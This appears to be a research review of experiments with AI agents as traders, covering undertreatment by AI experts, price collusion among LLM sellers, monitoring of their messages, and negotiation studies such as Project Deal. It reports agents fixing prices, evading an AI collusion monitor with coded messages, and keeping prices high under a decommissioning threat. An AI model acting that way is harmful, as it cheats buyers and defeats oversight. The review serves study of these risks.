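The AI buyers did compare prices. In most of these markets, an expert who attracted any customers attracted three or more of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 among people. This competition pushed prices below those in the human markets in nearly every case. But the buyers gave too little weight to what the prices implied about treatment.

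Under verifiability, an expert who charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one earns 1 from either, so has no reason to cheat. An expert who charges 3 and 5 looks cheaper but would lose 1 on every big treatment, so a self-interested expert would always provide the small one. GPT-5.1's buyers preferred low prices like these. When experts had no objective, the ones that buyers chose under verifiability charged an average of 5.49 for the big treatment, which costs 6 to provide.

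The buyers didn't always leave the market when participating left them worse off. In the free market where they could recognise self-interested experts from earlier rounds, the four buyers together earned about 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

The efficiency figures need some caution. An expert who always provides the small treatment creates a surplus of 8 if the problem is small and loses 2 if it is big, for an average of 3. If all four buyers take part, efficiency should be about 32% with or without verifiability. With no objective, it was 47% without verifiability and 9% with it, although the experts undertreated almost every big problem in both conditions. The published payoffs imply that about 63% of the treated problems were small without verifiability, but only about 40% with it. Much of the apparent harm from verifiability may therefore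 come from an uneven draw of problems. The human figures are also not fully comparable with the AI figures, because human experts received 1.60 when they had no customers and AI experts received nothing.

The data on undertreatment avoid these difficulties, and they show that experts' motives mattered much more than verifiability. Across all the 16-round markets, including those where buyers could recognise experts, undertreatment was at least 87% when experts were self-interested or had no objective, and at most 13% when they cared about the buyer's payoff. Verifiability reduced undertreatment among people by 20 percentage points but barely changed it among the self-interested AI experts.

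The experiment compared a strong change in motives with a weak rule and a strong one, so it does not show that motives always matter more than rules. The strong rule, liability, had much of the same effect as the change in motives. It bans undertreatment outright, so even self-interested experts have to solve the buyer's problem, and overcharging only moves money from buyers to experts. Liability is harder to enforce outside a simulation, because a court may be unable to establish what the expert knew or did.

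The efficiency-loving experts paid for their customers' gains in the free market. They charged 3.43 on average, less than the average cost of 4 for honest treatment, and each lost about 0.80 per round. A real business could not do this for long without a subsidy. The inequity-averse experts roughly broke even in the free market. Under verifiability, they earned 0.85 per round, more than the self-interested experts' 0.54. But all four experts in a market had the same motive, so these profits don't show whether a fair-minded expert could survive against self-interested rivals.

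## Do AI traders go easy on rivals, and can the trading rules stop it?

The GPT-5.1 experts whose goal was to maximise the total payoff charged their customers very little. If they had been as accommodating to the other experts, for example by not undercutting them, their customers would have paid more. A cooperative agent can therefore push prices up or down, depending on whether it cooperates with its rivals or its customers.

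In the eight-trader market, where any price from 6 to 7 is competitive, the buyers gain 5 in total at 6.50. They gain 7 if the sellers with costs of 3 and 5 give in and sell at 5.50. If the sellers with costs of 3, 5 and 7 all refuse to go below 7.50, the buyers gain only 3.

At a price of 7.50, three sellers want to sell but only two buyers want to buy. If the seller who misses out is picked at random, the market loses an average of 2 of its maximum surplus of 10, because the seller with cost 7 sometimes sells in place of a cheaper one. The seller who misses out could have won a customer by asking 7.40, so going easy on rivals costs that seller money.

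Sellers may arrive at 7.50 by agreeing on it openly. They may also coordinate tacitly, with each seller keeping its price up because it expects rivals to respond to a cut by cutting their own prices. Or they may fail to compete, perhaps because they don't notice that a lower price would win a sale, or because somebody has told them to protect their margins. Buyers pay the same in each case, but banning messages between sellers only helps against open agreement.

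### Human sellers who could talk

In *The Opportunity for Conspiracy in Restraint of Trade*, Isaac and Plott (1981) gave people in laboratory markets the chance to conspire. The results fit the competitive model better than cartel models, but the attempted conspiracies had a measurable effect.

Isaac, Ramey and Williams then compared double auctions with posted prices. According to *Antitrust*, Wellford's (1993) survey of laboratory research, the four sellers sat in Arizona and traded by computer with buyers in Indiana. Between periods, they could leave their terminals and talk for four minutes. The rules barred them from paying one another or revealing their costs, and nobody told the buyers about the meetings.

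In three of the four double auctions, most prices were above the competitive range but well below the monopoly price. Conspiracies were more successful in the six markets with posted prices. One group reached the monopoly price, which left one of its four sellers without a customer, so the sellers took turns sitting out. Four other groups settled near a lower price at which each seller could sell one unit. The sixth group agreed on a price that happened to be competitive.

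Wellford concludes that prices in double auctions reach the competitive level even when sellers can talk to each other. That slightly overstates the results of these four sessions, but the double auction clearly made conspiracy harder.

One reason is that a double auction gives sellers repeated chances to profit by breaking a price agreement. Suppose the sellers with costs of 3, 5 and 7 have agreed on 7.50. The buyer with value 8 can bid 7.40, and any of the three can accept immediately. A seller who turns it down has to keep turning down such bids until the period ends, and another seller may give in first. Sellers who post prices choose only once per period, before they know who will fail to make a sale, and they can't change their prices when buyers go elsewhere.

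Bids also let buyers resist high prices. Wellford describes a double auction with a single seller where five buyers kept bidding low and turned down units that were worth more to them than the asking price. The seller didn't know their values, and the price fell to the competitive level. Buyers can refuse a posted price too, but other buyers don't see the refusal, so they can't join in.

Human sellers who couldn't talk to each other rarely kept prices up for long if there were more than two of them. Ketcham and colleagues recruited sellers who had tended to collude tacitly in earlier markets. Some tried to signal higher prices in the early periods, but they gave up and prices settled at the competitive level. In another experiment in Wellford's survey, Holt and Davis let one seller per period announce an "appropriate" price, and the others could agree or suggest going higher or lower. This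 did not lead to stable collusion either.

### AI sellers with a private channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues gave AI sellers a similar opportunity. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at 100 dollars, and five sellers had a cost of 80. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds and was prompted to maximise its company's profit. Each round, a seller could send one message to all the others, but the prompts contained no suggestions about what to write.

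Although the researchers call this market a continuous double auction, each agent makes only one offer per round. The software then matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the price halfway between its two offers. A seller who sees a new bid has to wait until the next round to respond, so the market lacks much of the constant temptation that may have undermined human conspiracies.

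The paper uses 90 as the competitive price because it is the midpoint between the buyers' value and the sellers' cost. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and identical sellers, every price from 80 to 100 is competitive. So an average price of 96 is not evidence of collusion by itself, and only the differences between conditions are informative.

| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit | Estimated lots traded, out of 150 |
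|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | 450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate, which divides the sellers' total profit by the average profit per lot.

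Letting sellers message each other raised the average price by 2.81 dollars, but the intervals for the two conditions overlap and each comes from only ten sessions. The agents' behaviour is clearer evidence. Sellers who could exchange messages kept their average ask above 90, and their asks grew more similar. Without messages, asks were no longer above 90 after the first ten rounds. In the first round, one seller proposed to "hold firm on higher asks for now" and warned the others against undercutting too quickly.

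The sellers apparently gained nothing from this, since they earned less in total when they could talk, although their results improved towards the end. Every trade creates a surplus of 20 whatever the price, so the number of trades determines efficiency. By the estimate in the table, the markets realised about 53% of the possible surplus without messages and 29% with them. The buyers probably lost more from missed trades than from higher prices. These estimates are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for profit without messages runs from 385 to 919.

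In the oversight condition, another AI agent read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The prompts included a warning that colluding sellers would lose their trading licence, and after a top score the software limited messages to five characters. Average prices fell from 90.52 to 86.24, and here the intervals don't overlap. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate, using messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow.

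Urgency had the largest effect on prices. The company's chief executive wrote that management was scoring the average price of each agent's completed trades and would decommission any agent that failed to maintain healthy margins. An agent can meet that requirement by refusing every cheap sale, whatever its rivals do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure may have made sellers reluctant to lower prices even if they weren't colluding.

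But the sellers also organised. In the tenth round of one session, a seller praised "seller unity" and urged the others to stay above 96.57, although nobody was buying. Open agreement and obedience to the chief executive both pushed prices in the same direction, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Oversight made almost no difference to the price when the sellers were under pressure from the chief executive.

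Sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to lower their asks for buyers, and they coordinated less with one another. Prices averaged 88.63 with Claude sellers and 91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, though the intervals again overlapped. A group with both kinds of seller averaged 89.37.

### Is a high price evidence of collusion?

Struski and colleagues criticise two common signs of collusion, high prices and repeated one-cent price cuts. Calling a high price collusive assumes that sellers who don't collude would reach the competitive price, but the AI agents in their double auctions often failed to do so. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a tiny price cut in a stalled market may signal a wish to cooperate. Agents in Struski's markets also changed their prices one cent at a time, but Struski and colleagues think they may have been anchoring on the offers they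 could see.

The criticism is convincing when the only evidence is a price level, but weaker when the comparison keeps the model and the market the same and changes only the oversight. Also, not all models have an upward bias that could be mistaken for collusion. GPT-5.4's average price in Struski's markets was at or below the competitive price in four of the five rounds.

Struski's markets are also an imperfect benchmark for honest trading, because the agents could still have coordinated tacitly. They couldn't send messages, but they met for five rounds and saw all the earlier offers. Adding a sixth seller to Agrawal's market would give a clearer test, because the competitive price would then be 80. If the sellers still asked 96, the one without a customer would be passing up a profitable sale.

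Researchers can also look for collusion in what agents write. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score each seller's reasoning, without the messages, for signs of coordination. The scorer was consistent, giving nearly identical results when it scored the same 500 rounds ten times, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

That problem is more serious in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, which reports on a sealed-bid market with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning sales, like the group in Arizona. OpenAI's o3 model rated the "illegality" of the agents' conduct, and the share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The report doesn't compare the resulting prices with a competitive price, so it shows that agents tried to fix prices but not how much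 this affected what buyers paid.

When the experimenters stopped sellers from messaging other sellers, some made deals with buyers instead. One Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so they would trade at 52. The o3 model rated this as severe collusion, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price in advance may just be haggling. A DeepSeek V3 seller used such a deal to sell for less than rival sellers were asking. These agents tended to cooperate with whoever they could talk to, which could raise or lower the price.

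### Sellers who post prices

Researchers first found AI collusion of this kind in markets where sellers set prices and buyers only choose. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents set prices for competing companies over many rounds, and the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose. The researchers traced the high prices partly to the agents' concern about starting a price war, which points to tacit coordination and not just a failure to compete.

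A calculation shows when that worry makes sense. Suppose *N* sellers each have a cost of 4, and buyers will pay up to 10. If all the sellers charge 10, each earns 6/*N* per buyer in every period. A seller who charges 9.99 wins all the customers and earns nearly 6 per buyer, but for only one period if the others respond by charging 4 from then on.

Let *d* be what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth to the seller today. Keeping the price at 10 is worth 6/*N* now, *d* × 6/*N* for the next period and so on, which adds up to 6/(*N*(1 − *d*)). This is at least 6 when

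d ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two sellers can therefore sustain the high price if *d* is at least 0.50. Three sellers need 0.67 and five need 0.80. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the joint profit and gains more by undercutting.

AI agents respond to patience and group size in roughly this way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents (those with a high *d*) raised prices by 36% in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and only 3% in groups of five. Impatient agents priced competitively. If these models didn't know how to compete, their patience should have made no difference. However, the experimenters specified how patient each agent was, which may have prompted it to apply textbook theory that it would not use in ordinary trading.

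Collusion also broke down when language models competed with Q-learning agents, which learn profitable prices by trial and error. The Q-learning agents could not interpret the language models' attempts to establish a high price, and prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. Experiments with identical agents may therefore overstate the risk of collusion in a market with many kinds of software.

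Two other studies support parts of the original finding. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt that had raised prices most in the original study again led to higher prices and profits than the other prompt, but the results were further from monopoly than with GPT-4. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, also found tacit collusion between two sellers. Outcomes depended on whether the experiment was in English or Portuguese, and communication between the sellers strengthened the effects.

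Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar markets with three to eight agents. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost immediately. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

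The agents matched one another's prices to the penny even when they couldn't communicate directly and saw only a public list of prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competition should also bring sellers with the same cost and the same product to a single price, close to that cost. Anthropic doesn't say how high the matched prices were, so the case for tacit collusion is weaker than the case for the explicit agreements.

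Agents that run on the same model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project's code. But similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment and lost much of their reward.

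### Dividing up the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by focusing on different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues studied this in markets where companies choose how much of several goods to produce and the price depends on the total quantity. The AI agents came to dominate particular goods without being told to collude.

For example, suppose two companies can each make two goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price of each good is 13 minus the total quantity of that good. If they compete in both goods and neither can gain by changing its own output, each makes 4 units of each good. The price is 5, and each company earns 16 per good, or 32 in total. If they instead take one good each, each company makes 6 units, sells them at 7 and earns 36.

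Both companies gain 4, while buyers pay more and get 6 units of each good instead of 8. Neither company has to name a price or refuse to undercut anyone, so this arrangement could be hard to spot from prices alone. But specialisation isn't always collusive, and it may benefit buyers if each company can make a different good more cheaply than the other. We therefore need to know the companies' costs to tell whether they are dividing the market or just using their strengths.

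### Can better rules keep prices down?

A warning in the prompt is the easiest remedy to add. In Garra's experiments, it lowered prices, but not to the level at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price. Garra then reduced the sellers' payoffs by the damages they might expect to pay for overcharging. This penalty brought prices close to that level, even under the prompt that had raised them most.

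Adding a seller that chose prices at random had the strongest effect. The AI sellers' prices fell below what theory predicts for a market with such a rival, so they charged less than would have been best for them individually. A high price is riskier when a rival outside the coordination may undercut it at any time, so this remedy doesn't require the sellers to obey a rule or anyone to read their messages.

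Direct supervision works less consistently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared several kinds of antitrust review and found that a veto over prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level but left GPT-5.4 mini's above it. People also differ in how they respond to enforcement. In an experiment by Gerety that Wellford describes, students and prisoners were about equally inclined to conspire until a random fine became possible. The students then worried too much about the size of the fine, while the prisoners focused on the low chance of getting caught.

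A double auction might work better than supervision, since it gives each seller repeated chances to break an agreement and lets buyers make their own bids. But none of these studies tested the same AI sellers in both a double auction and a posted-price market, as Isaac, Ramey and Williams did with people. The extra chances to cheat would also matter less with AI agents that don't take them, such as Struski's GPT-5.4 agents, which mostly didn't cheat even though they couldn't talk to each other.

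## What happens when accommodating agents meet harder bargainers?

Outside the laboratory, accommodating agents will trade with people and agents that bargain harder. These harder bargainers might bring prices back to the competitive level, or they might only take the gains that accommodating agents give up.

Economists have asked a similar question about rationality. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985) considered markets where some people accurately predict what others will do and the rest don't. Which group has more influence on the outcome depends on how people want to respond to one another.

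Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, and 40 always take the northern one out of habit. If the other 60 expect this, 10 will go north and 50 south, so each road carries 50 cars, just as it would if all the drivers had thought about which road to take. But suppose 100 traders choose between two online marketplaces, and each wants to be where the others are. If 40 always use the same site out of habit, the remaining 60 have good reason to join them, even if the other site is a little better.

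Choices are strategic substitutes if people want to do less of something when others do more of it, as with the roads, and strategic complements if they want to do more of it, as with the marketplaces. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, review evidence that a rational minority may be enough to produce the rational outcome when choices are substitutes. When choices are complements, a little irrationality can change the outcome a lot.

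A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the best choice for each trader who responds to the market is *k* + *b* × *A*, where *A* is the average choice of all traders. The number *b* is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. A share *s* of the traders don't respond, and their choice always misses the equilibrium by 1. The average then misses it by

s / (1 − (1 − s)b)

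| Traders who respond | Substitutes (b = −2) | No influence (b = 0) | Complements (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

A fifth of the traders can remove 43% of the error with substitutes, but with complements even four-fifths leave more than half of it.

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* describes an experiment by Fehr and Tyran on how prices adjust to a change in the money supply that everyone expects. Some subjects confused amounts of money with what they could buy, or stuck too closely to old prices. Prices still adjusted extremely quickly when choices were substitutes, but very slowly when they were complements.

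These studies are about mistakes, whereas an accommodating agent may concede on purpose. But the model only requires that some traders respond to the market while others follow a habit, and an agent with a fixed concession bias is following a habit.

### When can a few traders correct the price?

Choices of how much to produce are usually substitutes, meaning that when one company produces less, its rival produces more. In the earlier example, where two companies have a cost of 1 per unit and the price is 13 minus the total quantity, each competing company makes 4 units and earns 16. If one makes only 3 to be considerate to its rival, the rival earns the most by making 4.5. The price then rises from 5 to 5.50. It would have risen to 6 if the rival had kept making 4, so the rival's extra output undoes half of the price increase. The rival's profit rises to 20.25, while the considerate company's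 falls to 13.50.

When one seller changes its posted price, its rivals usually do best by moving theirs in the same direction. Suppose two cafes have a cost of 4 per meal, and each sells 10 − 2*p* + *r* meals, where *p* is its own price and *r* is the other cafe's. When they compete, both charge 6. If one raises its price to 8, the other, acting in its own interest, does best by charging 6.50, which raises the average price further. Sellers can also follow each other to lower prices, as Garra's AI sellers did when they charged less after a seller with random prices joined them.

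A minority of buyers who compare posted prices helps the others, but only in proportion to its size. In the earlier market with a cost of 4 and a limit of 10, the average price falls by 0.60 for every additional tenth of buyers who compare.

When two traders haggle in private, a hard bargainer changes only the price of that deal, unless the other trader can leave for a better one.

A double auction is closer to the case of substitutes, because several traders can compete for the same bargain. In the continuous auction where all eight traders quoted their reservation prices, they traded at 7, 3 and 5 and realised 70% of the surplus. Suppose the buyer with value 10 bargains harder, turns down the ask of 7 and waits for the seller with cost 3. This buyer pays 3, and the buyer with value 8 later pays 5. The buyer with value 4 can no longer afford anything on offer. The right traders now trade,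 so the market realises the full surplus of 10, but both prices are below the competitive range of 6 to 7, and the sellers earn nothing.

Now suppose the buyers with values 8 and 6 also bargain hard, and all three buyers are bidding before the sellers with costs 3 and 5 arrive. Only those two sellers can sell for less than 7, so the buyers outbid one another until the price reaches 6 and the buyer with value 6 drops out. The two sellers still ask only for their costs, but they receive about 6 because the buyers have already bid that much. Accommodating sellers can therefore get a competitive price if enough self-interested buyers compete for what they sell.

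### People and programs in one auction

More skilful traders don't always have this effect in a real double auction. In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) at IBM let people and programs trade in the same market for the first time. Some programs were based on Cliff's ZIP traders, and others estimated how likely each possible offer was to succeed.

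Markets of only people and markets of only programs had both been efficient, with prices that converged. When people and programs traded together, the programs consistently earned significantly more than the people, and many trades kept happening far from the competitive price.

The people in this experiment weren't trying to be generous, so the experiment is only a rough guide to markets with accommodating agents. Speed may also have mattered, since a program can accept a good offer before a person finishes reading it. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, De Luca and Cliff (2011) ran similar markets with newer programs, and a strategy called Adaptive-Aggressive did best.

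A trading agent can improve a market made up of its own kind but lose out in a mixed one. *Exploring Assignment-Adaptive (ASAD) Trading Agents* tested programs that adapt to the values or costs they receive. When these programs traded only with each other, the market returned to equilibrium faster after a shock than a market of ordinary ZIP traders did. But in mixed markets the ZIP traders earned more, apparently because they could use the other programs' behaviour as a signal. Testing an agent only against copies of itself can therefore give the wrong idea of how well it will serve its user.

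People may also trade differently when they know that programs are present. According to *Interaction of Human and Artificial Agents on Double Auction Markets*, telling people about the programs made their trading more efficient, although adding programs did not necessarily make the market more efficient.

There is less evidence on language models in mixed auctions. Mixing models did not prevent the missed trades in Erdogan's sealed auctions. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* had ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid against simulated human bidders for items whose value was uncertain but the same to everyone. The language models sometimes bid so aggressively that they won at a loss, and the bids that game theory recommends were then not always the best response. A self-interested trader may therefore have to learn how the AI agents in a market behave, as well as calculate what rational opponents would do.

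### Fifteen thousand negotiations

The largest comparison of AI models haggling in pairs is *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). Five models from 2025 negotiated over items from Craigslist and Amazon, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

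The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and they take turns for up to ten rounds. Each agent knows only its own reservation price, and either can walk away. The table covers only the 400 of the 600 items for which a profitable deal was possible. The surplus shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals made as buyer | Share as seller | Deals made as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
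| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and made the most deals, both as buyer and as seller. Its sellers opened at about three times their cost, compared with about twice for other models' sellers. The o3 sellers then gave up a larger fraction of their remaining profit per round than any other model's sellers. How fast an agent concedes is therefore a poor measure of how accommodating it is, unless we also know its opening offer.

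As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, took the smallest share and made the fewest deals, even though the prompts recommended aggressive opening offers and shrinking concessions. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that accommodating buyers get smaller shares and fewer deals. Fast concessions easily explain the smaller share, but they should make deals easier to reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to walk away early, so its missed deals may come from impatience rather than its concessions. One such buyer isn't enough to separate the two effects.

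A hard bargainer can also end up charging buyers different prices for the same item. The o3 sellers took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash buyers but 67.7% from o3 buyers. At those shares, an item that costs the seller 100 and is worth 200 to either buyer would sell for about 188 to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 168 to o3. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, since the seller uses the negotiation to find out how much each buyer will pay. A competing seller might undercut the price of 188, but buyers in this experiment couldn't switch sellers.

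Hard bargaining did not generally reduce total surplus, since o3 completed nearly all the deals worth making. The exception was the 200 items that cost the seller more than they were worth to the buyer. Any deal on these items destroys surplus and leaves at least one side with a loss. Facing an o3 buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a loss on 11.5% of these items and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers on 9.5%, while o3 sellers never did. Buyers using other models almost never got a seller to accept a loss, so some agents accept losses only when they face a tough enough opponent.

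Training can also change how readily an agent concedes. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, the models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they made fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then increased the number of deals and reduced the models' share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal, so the models learned mainly to reach agreement. An agent can therefore learn to concede without being trained to be kind or helpful.

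### A stronger model on one side of the deal

Anthropic's Project Deal tested a mix of stronger and weaker agents that traded real belongings on behalf of real people. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic then ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

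The 186 deals came from one of the all-Opus markets, the only one whose trades the participants carried out. Across all four markets, the agents made 782 deals, with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05.

When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. The folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, even though it had the same owner and buyer in both markets.

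A seller's opening price can affect what it learns about demand. When an Opus agent asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers bid the price up to 65. A Haiku agent selling the ruby asked for 40 and let a buyer talk it down to 35. Because it opened low, it never learned that buyers were willing to pay much more.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. When Anthropic compared the same items, having Haiku cost a buyer only $2.45. Much of the $5.55 gap may therefore reflect which items the two kinds of buyer chose rather than how well they bargained.

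Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. Buyers who asked for it paid no less than others. This fits the earlier finding that giving an agent a number to bargain with does more than giving it general advice. However, participants chose their own instructions, so Anthropic could not compare the same person with and without them.

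People with weaker agents mostly did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. This difference could easily be due to chance. But at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

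If users can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have little reason to switch to a better one. Smith's sellers stopped selling too cheaply after they heard what other sellers were getting. In Project Deal, participants had no market price to compare their results with.

Project Deal has no known competitive price, because most of the items were one of a kind and nobody assigned values and costs as Smith did. It shows that a stronger agent gets more of the gains from trade, but not whether a mix of agents brings prices closer to the competitive level or further from it.

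### Trading books without money

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Participants told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, and their agents then bartered with one another. Barter has no money price, so the experiment tests whether agents find good matches for their users, not whether they find a competitive price.

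Anthropic also had participants rank ten books to check how well the agents knew participants' tastes. When comparing two books, an agent agreed with its user about which was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users.

Anthropic then repeated each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did. But bargaining skill can't make up for not knowing what the user wants. If an agent is wrong about which of two books its user prefers, it may hold out for the one its user likes less.
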